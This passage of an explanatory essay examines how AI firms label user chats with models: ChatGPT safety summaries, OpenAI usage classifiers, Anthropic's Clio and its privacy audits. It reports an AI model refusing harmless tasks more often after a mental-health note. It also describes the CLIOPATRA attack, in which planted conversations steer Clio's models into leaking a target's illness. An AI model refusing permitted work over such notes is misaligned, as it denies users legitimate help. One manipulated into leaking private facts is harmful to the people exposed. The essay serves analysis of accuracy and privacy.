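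Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks with no description, 38.1% with the bland personal description and 46.0% when the sentence about mental health was added. The bland description accounted for most of the increase, and the mental health sentence for nearly 8 points. The effect was smaller in several other models, and many of the differences could be due to chance after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons. In a smaller test, sentences about a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect.

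The experiment makes it plausible that a note about somebody's mental state could affect help with a spreadsheet. However, its prompts were not safety summaries, and OpenAI says it trained ChatGPT not to overreact to safety summaries. Refusals of the harmful tasks mostly rose as well, so some of the extra caution was useful.

Such caution can hurt users. In interviews reported in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), users said refusals felt particularly invalidating when the system wrongly treated them as risky or malicious. One woman who used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance and mental health support found its deflections "insulting", and would have preferred it to ask what she meant before refusing. Asking first also seems a sensible way to use a safety summary. If ChatGPT asked the novelist whether her question was about the book, a mistaken summary would delay her by a few seconds, and a correct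 one would still have prompted ChatGPT to check on somebody in danger. An outright refusal is worse, especially for people who have good reason to discuss suicide often, such as nurses and crime writers.

### No documented way to see or correct a safety summary

OpenAI does not document any way for users to view, correct or delete a safety summary. The memory page lets users correct only remembered information used in personalisation. OpenAI does not say whether deleting the original chat deletes the summary, or whether ChatGPT would tell users that a summary exists if they asked. Users' legal rights of access and correction may go beyond the product's controls.

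A good argument against letting users delete these summaries is that somebody planning an attack would do it, and somebody planning suicide might too. The argument is weaker against letting users read a summary or add a correction. Reading one could upset a person in crisis or teach somebody else which phrases to avoid, but the novelist could explain that the pills were for a character, and the original note could stay beside her explanation. For now, she would have to wait for a mistaken summary to expire, and OpenAI hasn't published how long that takes.

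## OpenAI's automated studies of how people use ChatGPT

OpenAI also uses auxiliary models for research. Unlike a safety summary, which affects the replies one person gets, a research label is used only to calculate percentages. The best-known study is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper that OpenAI's economists wrote with the Harvard economist David Deming and released in September 2025. It covers 1.5 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. According to OpenAI's public summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages were "Asking", 40% "Doing" and 11% "Expressing". About 30% of use was for work, and three quarters of conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing.

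These percentages come from a model's labels of users' messages, not from a survey of the users, so they depend on the categories in the model's prompts and on how well it applied them.

### Whose messages OpenAI counts

OpenAI now publishes similar figures regularly as OpenAI Signals. In a guide to the first release, OpenAI describes a sample of 100,000 consumer messages for each month from July 2024 to December 2025. The messages came from accounts with a declared age of at least 18, and OpenAI removed personal details before running the classifiers. It weighted the messages slightly so that each day counted in proportion to its traffic. OpenAI (2026) explained in a report introducing Signals that it excludes people who have opted out of having their chats used for training.

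Leaving out users who opt out respects their choice but may skew the results, since they may well be discussing something unusually private. The figures also count messages rather than people, so a user who sends fifty short questions counts fifty times as much as one who sends a single long one.

OpenAI updated Signals on 26 October 2026, extending the data to September 2026. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes company accounts, which have their own page, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Excluding Codex could distort the trends, because if programmers move their work there from ChatGPT, the share of technical help in Signals will fall even if they are using more AI. OpenAI does not announce any change in the labelling method on the individual data page.

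### The labels and their boundaries

OpenAI has published the full prompts for four of the paper's classifiers, and says that the first Signals release used the same ones. Three of them label only the last message the model is given, using the earlier messages as context, because a request such as "make it shorter" means little on its own. The fourth, for work activities, considers one or more of the user's messages together, and its prompt warns that the text may be cut off. The novelist's two requests might get these labels:

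| Label | Choices | Question about sleeping pills | Request to tighten the CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Yes or no | No, or yes if the model treats the novel as a job | Probably yes |
| Intent | Asking, Doing or Expressing | Asking | Doing |
| Topic | 24 categories | Health, specific information or fiction | Editing the user's text |
| Work activity | 332 activities, or unclear | "Research healthcare issues" or "Develop news, entertainment, or artistic content" | "Edit written materials or documents" |

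According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-5 mini, one of its smaller models, to match conversations to work activities. The activities come from O*NET, a US government classification of what people do in their jobs.

OpenAI merges the 24 topics into seven groups for publication, and the boundaries between these groups can be arbitrary. In the topic prompt's examples, "How do black holes work?" is tutoring, which falls under practical guidance, while "What is regenerative agriculture?" is specific information, which falls under seeking information. A question about what to do for a tenth anniversary falls under self-expression, but a request for anniversary gift ideas falls under practical guidance.

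The three-quarters figure is therefore more reliable than the share of any one group within it. The novelist's question could count as writing, practical guidance or seeking information, depending on which topic the model picked. All three groups are in the total, so mistaking one for another changes their shares but not the sum.

The work-activity classifier also has to write a sentence explaining its choice. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a financial analysis of a company "we're looking to acquire", and the classifier writes that the analysis is for an acquisition. OpenAI publishes only percentages for each activity, but the explanations are short summaries of what users wanted, much like Clio's conversation summaries.

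Microsoft's study *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers M365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that companies provide to their staff. The study's classifier can assign several work activities to one conversation, so the novelist's research and her CV could both appear in the results. It labels what the user wanted separately from what Copilot did, and on average it found 1.7 activities on the user's side and 3.3 on Copilot's.

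### How accurate the labels are

Because the prompts are public, outsiders can try them on conversations that users hand over voluntarily. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) did this in a study that shares its main title, *How People Use ChatGPT*, with OpenAI's paper. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their ChatGPT histories and ran the prompts on 202,590 conversations. One of the two researchers then labelled 194 of the conversations by hand without seeing the model's labels.

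On intent, the model and the researcher agreed 81% of the time. However, when one category is much more common than the others, two labellers will often agree by luck. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the labellers agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Kappa for intent was 0.55, which implies that the labellers would have agreed by chance in about 58% of cases. Kappa ranged from 0.44 in Nigeria to 0.72 in Brazil.

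The Asking and Doing labels were fairly reliable, with F1 scores of 84% and 77%, but the Expressing label was not. The model identified 78% of the conversations that the researcher considered expressive, but the researcher agreed with only 35% of its Expressing labels. The errors tended to occur in conversations that combined something personal with an ordinary request. For example, one user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does.

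Precision and recall allow a rough correction of the share labelled Expressing. Of every 100 conversations with that label, 35 are labelled correctly. Those 35 are 78% of all the truly expressive conversations, so the true number is about 45. By the end of the study period, the model was labelling roughly a fifth of conversations as Expressing, which the correction reduces to about 9%. The same correction would reduce OpenAI's 11% to about 5%, with the other 6 points going to Asking and Doing.

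I would not put much weight on that 5%.

It rests on one person's reading of 194 conversations, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had changed the definition of Expressing, limiting it to sharing emotions, statements or reflections and putting anything left over in a separate category. They also gave each whole conversation the most common label among the user's messages, whereas OpenAI counts single messages.

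OpenAI's original prompt gives five examples each of Asking and Doing but none of Expressing, which it defines only as neither asking for information nor requesting a task. A message that just says "thanks" fits that definition, so the 11% figure for Expressing does not measure how often people confide in ChatGPT. On the refreshed Signals page, OpenAI describes Expressing as sharing "views or feelings", which sounds much more intimate than the original definition.

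Trends are usually more reliable than levels, because a constant error rate affects every month alike. But if users learn to give more personal background with their requests, a model that mistakes this background for Expressing will make more errors over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that Expressing rose by 13.7 percentage points between users' first three active months and their last three, and some of that rise could come from such errors.

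Labels for work may be more reliable. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella tested a version from Anthropic that separates work, coursework and personal use, and got a kappa of 0.82. Its most common mistake was labeling personal conversations as work, which happened in 15 of the 194. If OpenAI's yes-or-no classifier tends to do the same, its 30% figure for work is somewhat too high. The researchers did not check the 24 topics by hand.

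Microsoft researchers have tested a classifier more thoroughly on real users' chats. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) had two people independently label 756 Bing Copilot conversations as schooling, work, leisure and so on, after software had removed personal details. The two people agreed on 69.8% of the conversations, while the model agreed with one of them on 73.8%. Much of the disagreement therefore came from ambiguous conversations rather than a poor model. Daepp and Slaughter call the overall reliability moderate, but comparable to or better than that of similar work, including OpenAI's paper.

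Their classifier improved substantially when a model first summarised a user's conversations and then used that summary to label each one. This would probably help with the novelist, whose other chats might show that she writes fiction. But it means building a small profile of every user to count what they do. Daepp and Slaughter deleted the underlying user data after the classifiers had run.

### What it means that researchers read no messages

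OpenAI says that "researchers did not read user messages" for the 2025 paper, and makes the same promise for Signals. This would prevent an economist working on the paper from browsing questions about sleeping pills or recognising an acquaintance from the details. For Signals, OpenAI also adds random noise to the statistics to hide the effect of any single message.

The promise covers only these studies and does not rule out other staff reading conversations for other reasons, such as safety. A model still processes every sampled message. Removing names and addresses first does not make the text anonymous, because users also describe their workplaces, illnesses and relatives. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who removed personal details from their own data, warn that no automatic method reliably catches all such details.

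As with Clio, errors are harder to notice when nobody can read the messages. If the model labelled thousands of questions from novelists as health advice, the economists would see only a slightly larger health category. They can test the classifier on other conversations, but those may differ from the ones it labels.

Outsiders can check even less. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lets anyone reuse the Signals percentages with attribution, but the files contain neither the messages nor their individual labels. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, by contrast, released the label for each conversation and plan to give academics controlled access to some of the text. OpenAI could not reasonably do that with the chats of people who never agreed, but it could ask a few thousand users for permission and let independent researchers label their messages, which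 would show how far off the published shares are.

Microsoft made a similar promise for M365 Copilot. Counts and colleagues worked in what they call an "eyes-off" environment, where nobody could view the raw conversations. They released only figures based on at least five users from five customer organisations. This minimum also protects employers, since rivals might learn something from statistics about a single company's staff.

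### Classifying feelings

Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had used automatic labels to study a more sensitive subject, users' emotional well-being. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 classifiers over more than 3 million conversations without human review. Five broad classifiers tested for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence on the chatbot. After a positive result, narrower classifiers checked, for example, whether the user preferred ChatGPT to people or whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name.

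This system would probably not mislabel the novelist, because its prompt instructs the model to disregard the content of a story that a user wants help writing and allows the answer "unsure". Mislabeling might be more likely for other users. One classifier looks for signs of dependency, such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable, but its listed indicators include frustration when the chatbot fails to serve the user's purpose. That could include somebody who is merely annoyed by a wrong answer.

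Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples but did not publish accuracy figures. Better evidence comes from their comparison of the classifiers' results with survey answers from about 400 users who chatted mostly in English. Users who said they considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often. This suggests that the labels pick up real differences between groups, though they could still be wrong about many individuals. The researchers describe the results as statistics about patterns of use, not precise descriptions of single conversations.

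Phang and colleagues also ran a four-week experiment with 981 participants. The classifiers checked each message or exchange separately and labelled the whole conversation if any check was positive, so longer conversations were more likely to be falsely labelled. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and the errors are independent, a conversation with 50 messages has about a 39% chance of a false label. When the researchers adjusted for length, the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat, but the overall pattern remained. In the study of ordinary ChatGPT use, the model assessed each conversation as a whole, which avoids this source of error.

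Unlike the Signals percentages, these labels were linked to individual users. Phang and colleagues used internal user identifiers to follow heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. They could see whether a user's conversations were triggering the loneliness classifier more often, though nobody read what the user said. A few users triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations.

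The researchers say they stored only the categories and used the identifiers only to connect labels with each other and with survey answers. Participants in the experiment had explicitly consented to analysis of their individual data. For ordinary ChatGPT users, the researchers say they followed OpenAI's user data policy.

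## Anthropic's Clio and the accuracy of its descriptions

Anthropic built Clio to find topics that nobody had thought to list. It groups similar conversations first and then has a model name the groups, whereas OpenAI's researchers wrote their list of topics before a model labelled any messages. An analyst using Clio may therefore learn, without looking for it, that many people ask Claude to interpret their dreams. But a model writes both the descriptions of the conversations and the names of the categories, so mistakes can enter at either step.

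### How a research run works

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. For published research on how people use Claude.ai, Anthropic leaves out its business customers. In some runs, Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations directly, so short and long chats were equally likely to be included. In others, they sampled individual replies by Claude and then removed duplicates from the same conversation, which made a chat with forty replies far more likely to be included than a chat with one. An analyst can also narrow the sample by having a small model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics.

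Next, Clio works out the facets. Software computes the simple ones, such as the number of turns, and a model determines the rest. The main facet is the user's overall request. To keep the answers uniform, the software supplies the opening words, called a prefill ("The user's overall request for the assistant is to"), and the model completes the sentence. The prefill also makes it harder for the model to answer that the user did not really request anything.

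Clio then groups the written answers by their text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning. "Tighten a CV" and "improve a résumé" get similar numbers although they share hardly any words. A method called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters, k. It starts with k centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

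K-means has no category for outliers, so it assigns even a conversation unlike any other to the nearest cluster centre, however far away that is. Conversations also differ by degrees, so many of the boundaries between clusters are arbitrary. Tamkin and colleagues tried other clustering methods and found that k-means worked "surprisingly well" anyway.

To name a cluster, a larger model reads 50 summaries chosen at random from inside it and 50 from just outside it, so that the name will reflect what sets the cluster apart. The name can have at most ten words. The larger model is given only the summaries, so it cannot correct mistakes in them.

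A large run produces thousands of clusters, too many for anybody to browse, and Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It gathers similar clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, has the model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood, and merges the duplicates. The model then assigns every cluster to one of the broader categories and renames each category to match what it now contains. Clio repeats this until only a few categories remain at the top. A formula sets roughly how fast the number of categories shrinks from one level to the next:

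ratio between levels = (top categories ÷ base clusters)^(1 ÷ (number of levels − 1))

With three levels, from 1,000 base clusters to 10 top categories, each level should have one tenth as many groups as the level below it, so Clio aims for about 100 categories in the middle.

### From a video caption to business strategy

Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with chats from WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations that researchers collected by offering people free access to OpenAI's models. In one of them, a user wants a social media caption for a short video called "Why Your Local Small Business Should Be Using Video Marketing?" Clio processed the request as follows:

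| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Summary | The user wants a caption for a short video about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses |
| Base cluster | "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics" |
| Middle category | "Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms" |
| Top category | "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs" |

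The summary already replaces "video marketing" with "digital marketing", but this error is harmless here because the base cluster covers captions on any subject. The top category is harder to defend because it counts a request for one caption as business marketing, along with everything else in the base cluster, presumably including captions for holiday photos. Each step was probably a reasonable choice among the available categories, but someone who read only the top-level percentages would overestimate how many people use a chatbot to market a business.

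### Four layers of privacy protection

Clio protects privacy at four points. It bans identifying details in summaries and sets a minimum size for clusters. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the model that names the clusters is also told to leave out private information, although the naming prompt printed in their appendix contains no such instruction. Finally, a model reads the finished names and descriptions and removes any cluster that could still identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation, such as a business with 15 employees.

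To measure how much private information Clio removes, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate text from 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and counted scores of 1 and 2 as private. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information. Summarising them reduced the share to about 1.5%, a drop of about 85%. Of the cluster descriptions, which are all that analysts see in research runs, none was rated as private and nearly all scored 5.

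The scale measures whether text identifies somebody, regardless of how sensitive it is. One example in the rating model's instructions describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and gets a 5, because it gives no hint of who the user is. A summary saying that a user asked about a fatal dose of sleeping pills would also count as perfectly private, so this standard makes sense only for aggregate output.

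Finding no private descriptions is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Tamkin and colleagues do not give the number of clusters in this test. If each contained about 100 conversations, as they assume when estimating Clio's costs, there were only about 50 clusters, and finding no private descriptions in 50 is compatible with a true rate as high as 6%. The rating model was also a version of Claude, the same kind of model Clio uses for its final privacy check. The rating model judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but people or models had deliberately inserted the private details in those examples. If Claude fails to recognise some type of identifying detail, both the privacy check and the test could miss it.

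Tamkin and colleagues relied on testing because formal guarantees, such as differential privacy, are hard to apply to free text. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system publishes. Outsiders have since tested Clio's privacy more directly by trying to identify people from its published clusters.

### The accuracy tests of 2024

For the 2024 paper, reviewers checked 200 conversations by hand. Half were a random sample from Claude.ai, and half had ended with a message that Anthropic's safety system flagged. The reviewers judged 93% of the summaries of random chats accurate, and 98% of the summaries of flagged ones. With 100 chats in each group, the true error rate for ordinary conversations could plausibly be between 3% and 14%, and the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

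If the difference is real, it may be because summaries of long chats tend to keep the more harmful requests. A reviewer reading a flagged chat would look mainly for the harmful request, and so might judge a summary accurate even if it contained little else.

Clio's instructions make this bias unsurprising. They tell the model that being specific about potentially harmful conversations is "necessary for effective monitoring".

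The error also affects the statistics, because Clio clusters the summaries rather than the transcripts. If the novelist spent an afternoon with Claude on her CV, a cover letter and a household budget, and asked one question about sleeping pills, Clio might count the whole conversation as being about medication. If this happens often, the published share of job applications will be too low and the share of worrying subjects too high. Sampling by reply makes this worse, because it gives extra weight to long chats, where summaries omit things.

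The reviewers and the model also scored the same 200 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.84, where 1 would mean that both put the conversations in exactly the same order. They therefore agreed well about which conversations were more concerning than others. The correlation is weaker evidence that the model's scores were accurate, since a model that scored nearly everything a point too high could still rank the conversations correctly.

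The reviewers checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. The cluster names were accurate for 99% of the clusters made from random chats and 96% of those made from flagged ones. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these misfits were mild, such as a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about business case studies.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole pipeline on conversations that Claude had invented, so that they knew the right answers in advance. The ordinary set had 19,476 conversations in 15 languages and 20 broad categories. Clio summarised and clustered them, then matched its clusters to the categories. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

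Accuracy was only 84% on a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects, where mistakes are most likely to matter. Tamkin and colleagues partly blame the test data, since Claude was reluctant to write such conversations and wrote some of them badly. They also point to overlapping categories, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the gap would disappear with better data.

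Live traffic is probably harder for Clio than either test. Claude wrote each invented conversation to fit a single subcategory, but real users move between unrelated topics, such as sleeping pills and CVs. The researchers also supplied the names of the categories. When Clio created its own, the results were mostly sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", a name that is technically correct but gives an analyst almost no information.

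### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

In February 2026, Anthropic began working with three outside groups to let them use Clio for their own research. Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied how people and AI divide up work. The Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time Claude Code saves programmers. Each group wrote its own facets, and Anthropic ran each group's facets on about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

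Anthropic chose groups it already knew and paid for the runs, but it did not control their conclusions. It could review their work only to check accuracy, protect users' privacy, and withhold its own confidential information and information that might help people break its rules. Anthropic staff read every cluster description before release and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study. Most descriptions of misuse remained because Anthropic withheld only those that showed how users had got around its safeguards.

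The outside groups asked harder questions than those in the 2024 tests. A transcript usually makes it fairly clear what a user asked for, but it is much more a matter of judgement whether the user was frustrated or the task was important. Anthropic warns in its guidance to the researchers that the 2024 accuracy figures apply to descriptions of topics. It did not validate facets about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions in that paper, and says nobody should cite the published figures as support for them.

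*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Stanford researchers tested their questions on WildChat because they could not read any of the Claude conversations. For each facet, they labelled ten conversations by hand and compared their labels with a small Claude model's. The model agreed with them only 56% of the time at first. They then rewrote the instructions until it agreed on all ten.

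A perfect score on ten conversations is weak evidence of accuracy. A model that gives the right label only 74% of the time would still get a perfect score on about one in 20 sets of ten. Rewriting the instructions to suit the same ten conversations makes a perfect score more likely, but the score is then little evidence of how accurately the model would label others.

Shao and colleagues then ran their facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how widely the labels were spread, using normalised entropy:

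normalised entropy = −(sum of p × log p for every label) ÷ log K

Here p is the share of conversations with a given label, and K is the number of possible labels. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. The facet for how much was at stake in a task scored 0.75. The measure can show that a question puts nearly every conversation in one category, but it can't detect wrong answers, because labels assigned at random with equal probability would also score close to 1.

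Testing questions on WildChat was also imperfect preparation, because its users chat more casually and do more creative writing than Claude's. Anthropic reports that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Its own staff deal with such problems by refining their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not, because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review every time it shared new results. Shao and colleagues expect that only a small number of conversations in their study have wrong labels, but they had no way to check this on the Claude data.

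### How much depends on a question's wording

One of the Stanford facets sorted users by politeness. It labelled 81.5% of conversations "blunt", 11.6% "neutral" and 5.6% "polite", with very few "rude" or "deferential". If the labels are accurate, these figures suggest that most people are curt with Claude.

The definitions suggest otherwise. A blunt user makes "bare requests with no softening language", while a neutral one is matter-of-fact and "omits conventional politeness markers". A plain question such as "What does this medicine do?" fits both. The definition of "blunt" also mentions a failure to acknowledge Claude's replies, which is inevitable if the user sends only one message. If the definitions had been worded slightly differently, the model might have labelled most of the same people neutral. The politeness results score only about 0.40 on the measure of spread that Shao and colleagues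 used for their other facets. They report the percentages in an appendix and draw no conclusions from them.

Anthropic removed one facet from the Oxford data because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had led Clio to write misleading descriptions. Anthropic does not say what the question was. Staff could notice the problem because the descriptions looked wrong, but a mistake that produced believable descriptions would be much harder to spot.

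Wording also affects how people repeat the results. Anthropic announced that over half of Claude conversations in the Stanford study involved consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect other people or are hard to undo. The paper's figure is 56% of the conversations that had a task to assess. Since 34% of all conversations had none, consequential tasks appeared in only about 37% of the total. The definition is also broad enough to include an email to a client that needs careful wording, and probably the novelist's CV.

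### Forced answers

The Stanford facet for consequential tasks at least allowed the model to answer "not applicable". Without that option, a model will make a judgement about every conversation, even when the conversation does not support one. Anthropic gives the invented example of a facet about users' attitudes to running. If a user asks for book recommendations, the model might conclude that the user dislikes running because people read sitting down.

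The same thing can happen when researchers use a facet to ask what went wrong in a conversation. Claude will find some fault and state it plainly, even if it behaved well in that conversation. If nine out of ten conversations are fine, it will still produce ten criticisms. Anthropic strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm from such facets. Researchers should allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or first use a separate classifier to select the conversations that have a problem.

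Shao and colleagues followed the second approach for what they call friction, which includes misunderstandings, wrong answers and failed attempts. The model first checked whether a conversation contained any friction, and described the problem only if it did. It found friction in 49.7% of conversations. But the threshold is low, since a single "moment" of difficulty is enough, and two people working together for an hour would probably have one too.

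A smaller problem in the next step is that the instructions tell the model to answer "No friction detected" if there was none, but the prefill begins its answer with "The friction occurs when". If the model no longer finds any friction at this point, it still has to finish a sentence that assumes there was some. The earlier yes-or-no question should filter out most such cases, but not those where the model answered it incorrectly.

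Emotions create a further difficulty. Early results from Oxford indicate that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. That may well be true, but Claude judged both sides from the same transcripts, and a model might read a generally friendly chat as evidence of warmth in both. Some of the correlation could therefore come from the labelling. The Oxford group could test for this by having people label a few hundred public chats, with one person seeing only the user's messages and another only Claude's.

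METR's study depends on Claude's guesses about how long programming tasks would have taken without AI. METR checked such guesses against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. This supports using the guesses to compare tasks. However, if every guess were double the true time, the correlation would be just as strong and the study would overstate the time saved.

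In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared a model's labels with automatic records of whether each session had added or deleted any code. The records showed such changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code. This is a strong check because the records don't depend on anyone's interpretation, but there is no equivalent record for checking whether a user felt lonely.

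### Descriptions that "assume the worst"

Clio's descriptions also tend to sound more alarming than the conversations behind them. In examples Anthropic gives, Clio may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". In the last case, an outsider who saw only the cluster name could not tell that the answer was correct.

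Anthropic attributes the problem partly to its own instructions and partly to Claude's tendency to name a problem, even a minor one, when asked to characterise a conversation. In its prompts for building the hierarchy, Anthropic tells the model that "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". It also tells the model to assume neither good nor bad faith, which is hard to reconcile with that preference.

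These biases can compound. Suppose 100 people ask about medicines, most for ordinary reasons and a few in ways that suggest danger. The model might also mention a possible risk when summarising some of the harmless conversations. The naming model then reads a sample that mentions risk repeatedly and calls the cluster "Ask about dangerous doses of medication". Higher in the hierarchy, it may have to choose between that name and a milder one, and its instructions slightly favour the more alarming choice. The novelist's conversation is then counted as one about dangerous doses, even though no single step involved a serious mistake.

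Safety staff can check an alarming description against the conversations, but researchers cannot, so neutral instructions would be better when Clio is run for research. Anthropic recommends using the cluster descriptions to learn what kinds of problems occur, and says they cannot support strong claims about how common those problems are.

### What a 3% misfit means for 250,000 conversations

In a study the size of the Stanford one, a misfit rate of 3% would leave about 7,500 conversations in clusters where they do not clearly belong. If 7% of summaries are also inaccurate, as in the sample of random chats, and the two kinds of error are independent, about 24,000 conversations, nearly one in ten, would have a wrong summary, a doubtful cluster or both. Many of these errors would be slight, like the confusion of video and digital marketing. Clio can also leave out subjects from conversations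 it describes correctly. The 10% of conversations that cover several topics, roughly 25,000, would each have at least one subject missing from the results.

Such errors can have little effect on the published shares of large categories. If Clio assigns 25,000 conversations to software development and 750 of them (3%) belong elsewhere, removing them would lower the category's share from 10% to 9.7%, and adding back software conversations misplaced in other clusters would offset part of that drop. Small categories are much more easily distorted. The 3% is an average, and if 50 misplaced conversations end up in a cluster of 200, a quarter of that cluster is wrong.

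Cluster sizes also vary for reasons unrelated to users. Claude may describe the same activity in two ways, which can split it between two clusters, and Clio may combine groups that are too small to publish separately. According to Anthropic, two runs on identical data will produce different clusters. The company advises researchers to measure how common something is with a classifier that has fixed labels, and to use the clusters only to see what each label contains.

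Classifier errors matter most for very small percentages. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on another 250,000 conversations analysed with Clio. Users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke Anthropic's election rules. Even if the whole sample came from the United States, those shares would be about 25 and 5 conversations. A classifier that wrongly answered "yes" once in every 10,000 conversations would produce 25 false positives, and one that missed half the real cases would halve the count. Such requests are evidently rare on Claude, but the sample is too small to establish whether one kind is five times as common as the other.

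## Can published summaries reveal a person?

Anthropic put the results of its 2026 pilot online, so anyone can download the cluster descriptions and search them for people they know. If the novelist's conversation was in the sample, a stranger might try to work out from the descriptions that she had asked about sleeping pills. An employee with access to the original conversation could simply read it, and preventing that takes different safeguards. Publishing the descriptions can also harm a group, such as people who take sleeping pills, without identifying any of its members. Nearly all the research so far is about whether outsiders can learn about individuals from what is published.

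### Two weeks at Imperial College London

Before the release, Anthropic gave the clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, whose researchers had two weeks to try to identify users. They received $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available on request.

Anthropic wrote the threat model, which defines the attacker and what counts as a breach. The attacker is a "motivated intruder", a term from the UK's data protection regulator for a competent person who will use any public source to identify somebody. Anthropic assumes this intruder knows how Clio works, knows each study's research questions, and can search the web, public records and other published chats. The intruder succeeds by linking a named person to their use of Claude, by learning a sensitive fact about somebody identifiable or a small group such as one local congregation, or by discovering an organisation's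 secret plans.

Narrowing a cluster down to a few people can also breach their privacy, depending on the subject. Anthropic would worry much less about a list of twenty people who might like swimming than about a list of twenty who might want to leave their partners.

The auditors did not identify any users or find a breach, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description had kept phrases peculiar to that software. Anthropic does not count this as a breach, since using a popular program does not identify anyone. It thinks a company's private tool is very unlikely to surface in the same way, because many unrelated users would need to have it and the samples contained no business accounts. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, make the descriptions less likely to copy distinctive wording, and test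 future releases with the auditors' method.

Anthropic tolerates some smaller leaks. If it reports that 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% medium, readers can infer that the remaining conversation showed high frustration, even though Anthropic withheld that category because it was too small. Anthropic treats such an inference as a breach only if it leads to one of the harms in the threat model.

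The audit is fairly good evidence about an intruder who acts only after publication. However, the auditors could not test an intruder who adds conversations beforehand, because Anthropic had already drawn the samples. The threat model also excludes Anthropic's internal use of Clio.

Individual transcripts are much easier to trace to a person than cluster descriptions. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 anonymised interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search on 24 of the interviews with scientists. The models linked six interviews to specific scientific works, and in some cases to a single person. *AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and reports 43 verified matches, or 3.4%, although the dataset has no participant names to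 check them against. A scientist's account of an unusual experiment may contain several details that fit only one person. A cluster description is supposed to keep only what dozens of conversations have in common, so it leaves out most such details.

### An attacker who plants conversations

That protection weakens if most of the conversations in a cluster come from the attacker. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio from its published prompts and attacked it this way.

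The attacker wants to know which illness a particular person discussed with a chatbot. They already know the person's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from a friend or a social media post, and have a list of possible illnesses. They also need accounts on the service, some idea of the minimum cluster size, and access to the finished descriptions. The attacker uses the accounts to plant conversations designed to end up in the same cluster as the target's and to manipulate Clio's models into including the illness in the description. Because the planted conversations count towards the minimum size, the target's conversation is hidden only among the attacker's own.

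To avoid exposing real patients, Annamalai and colleagues invented 100 medical chats and added them one at a time to 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. They report that the attacker recovered the illness in up to 65% of cases with nearly 100% precision. The 65% figure is for a copy of Clio that ran on Alibaba's Qwen models. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote the prompts, the attacker named an illness for 17 of the 100 chats, all correctly, and got no clear answer for the rest. With so few answers, the true precision could be as low as about 84%, which is still far better than the 22% achieved by a model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone.

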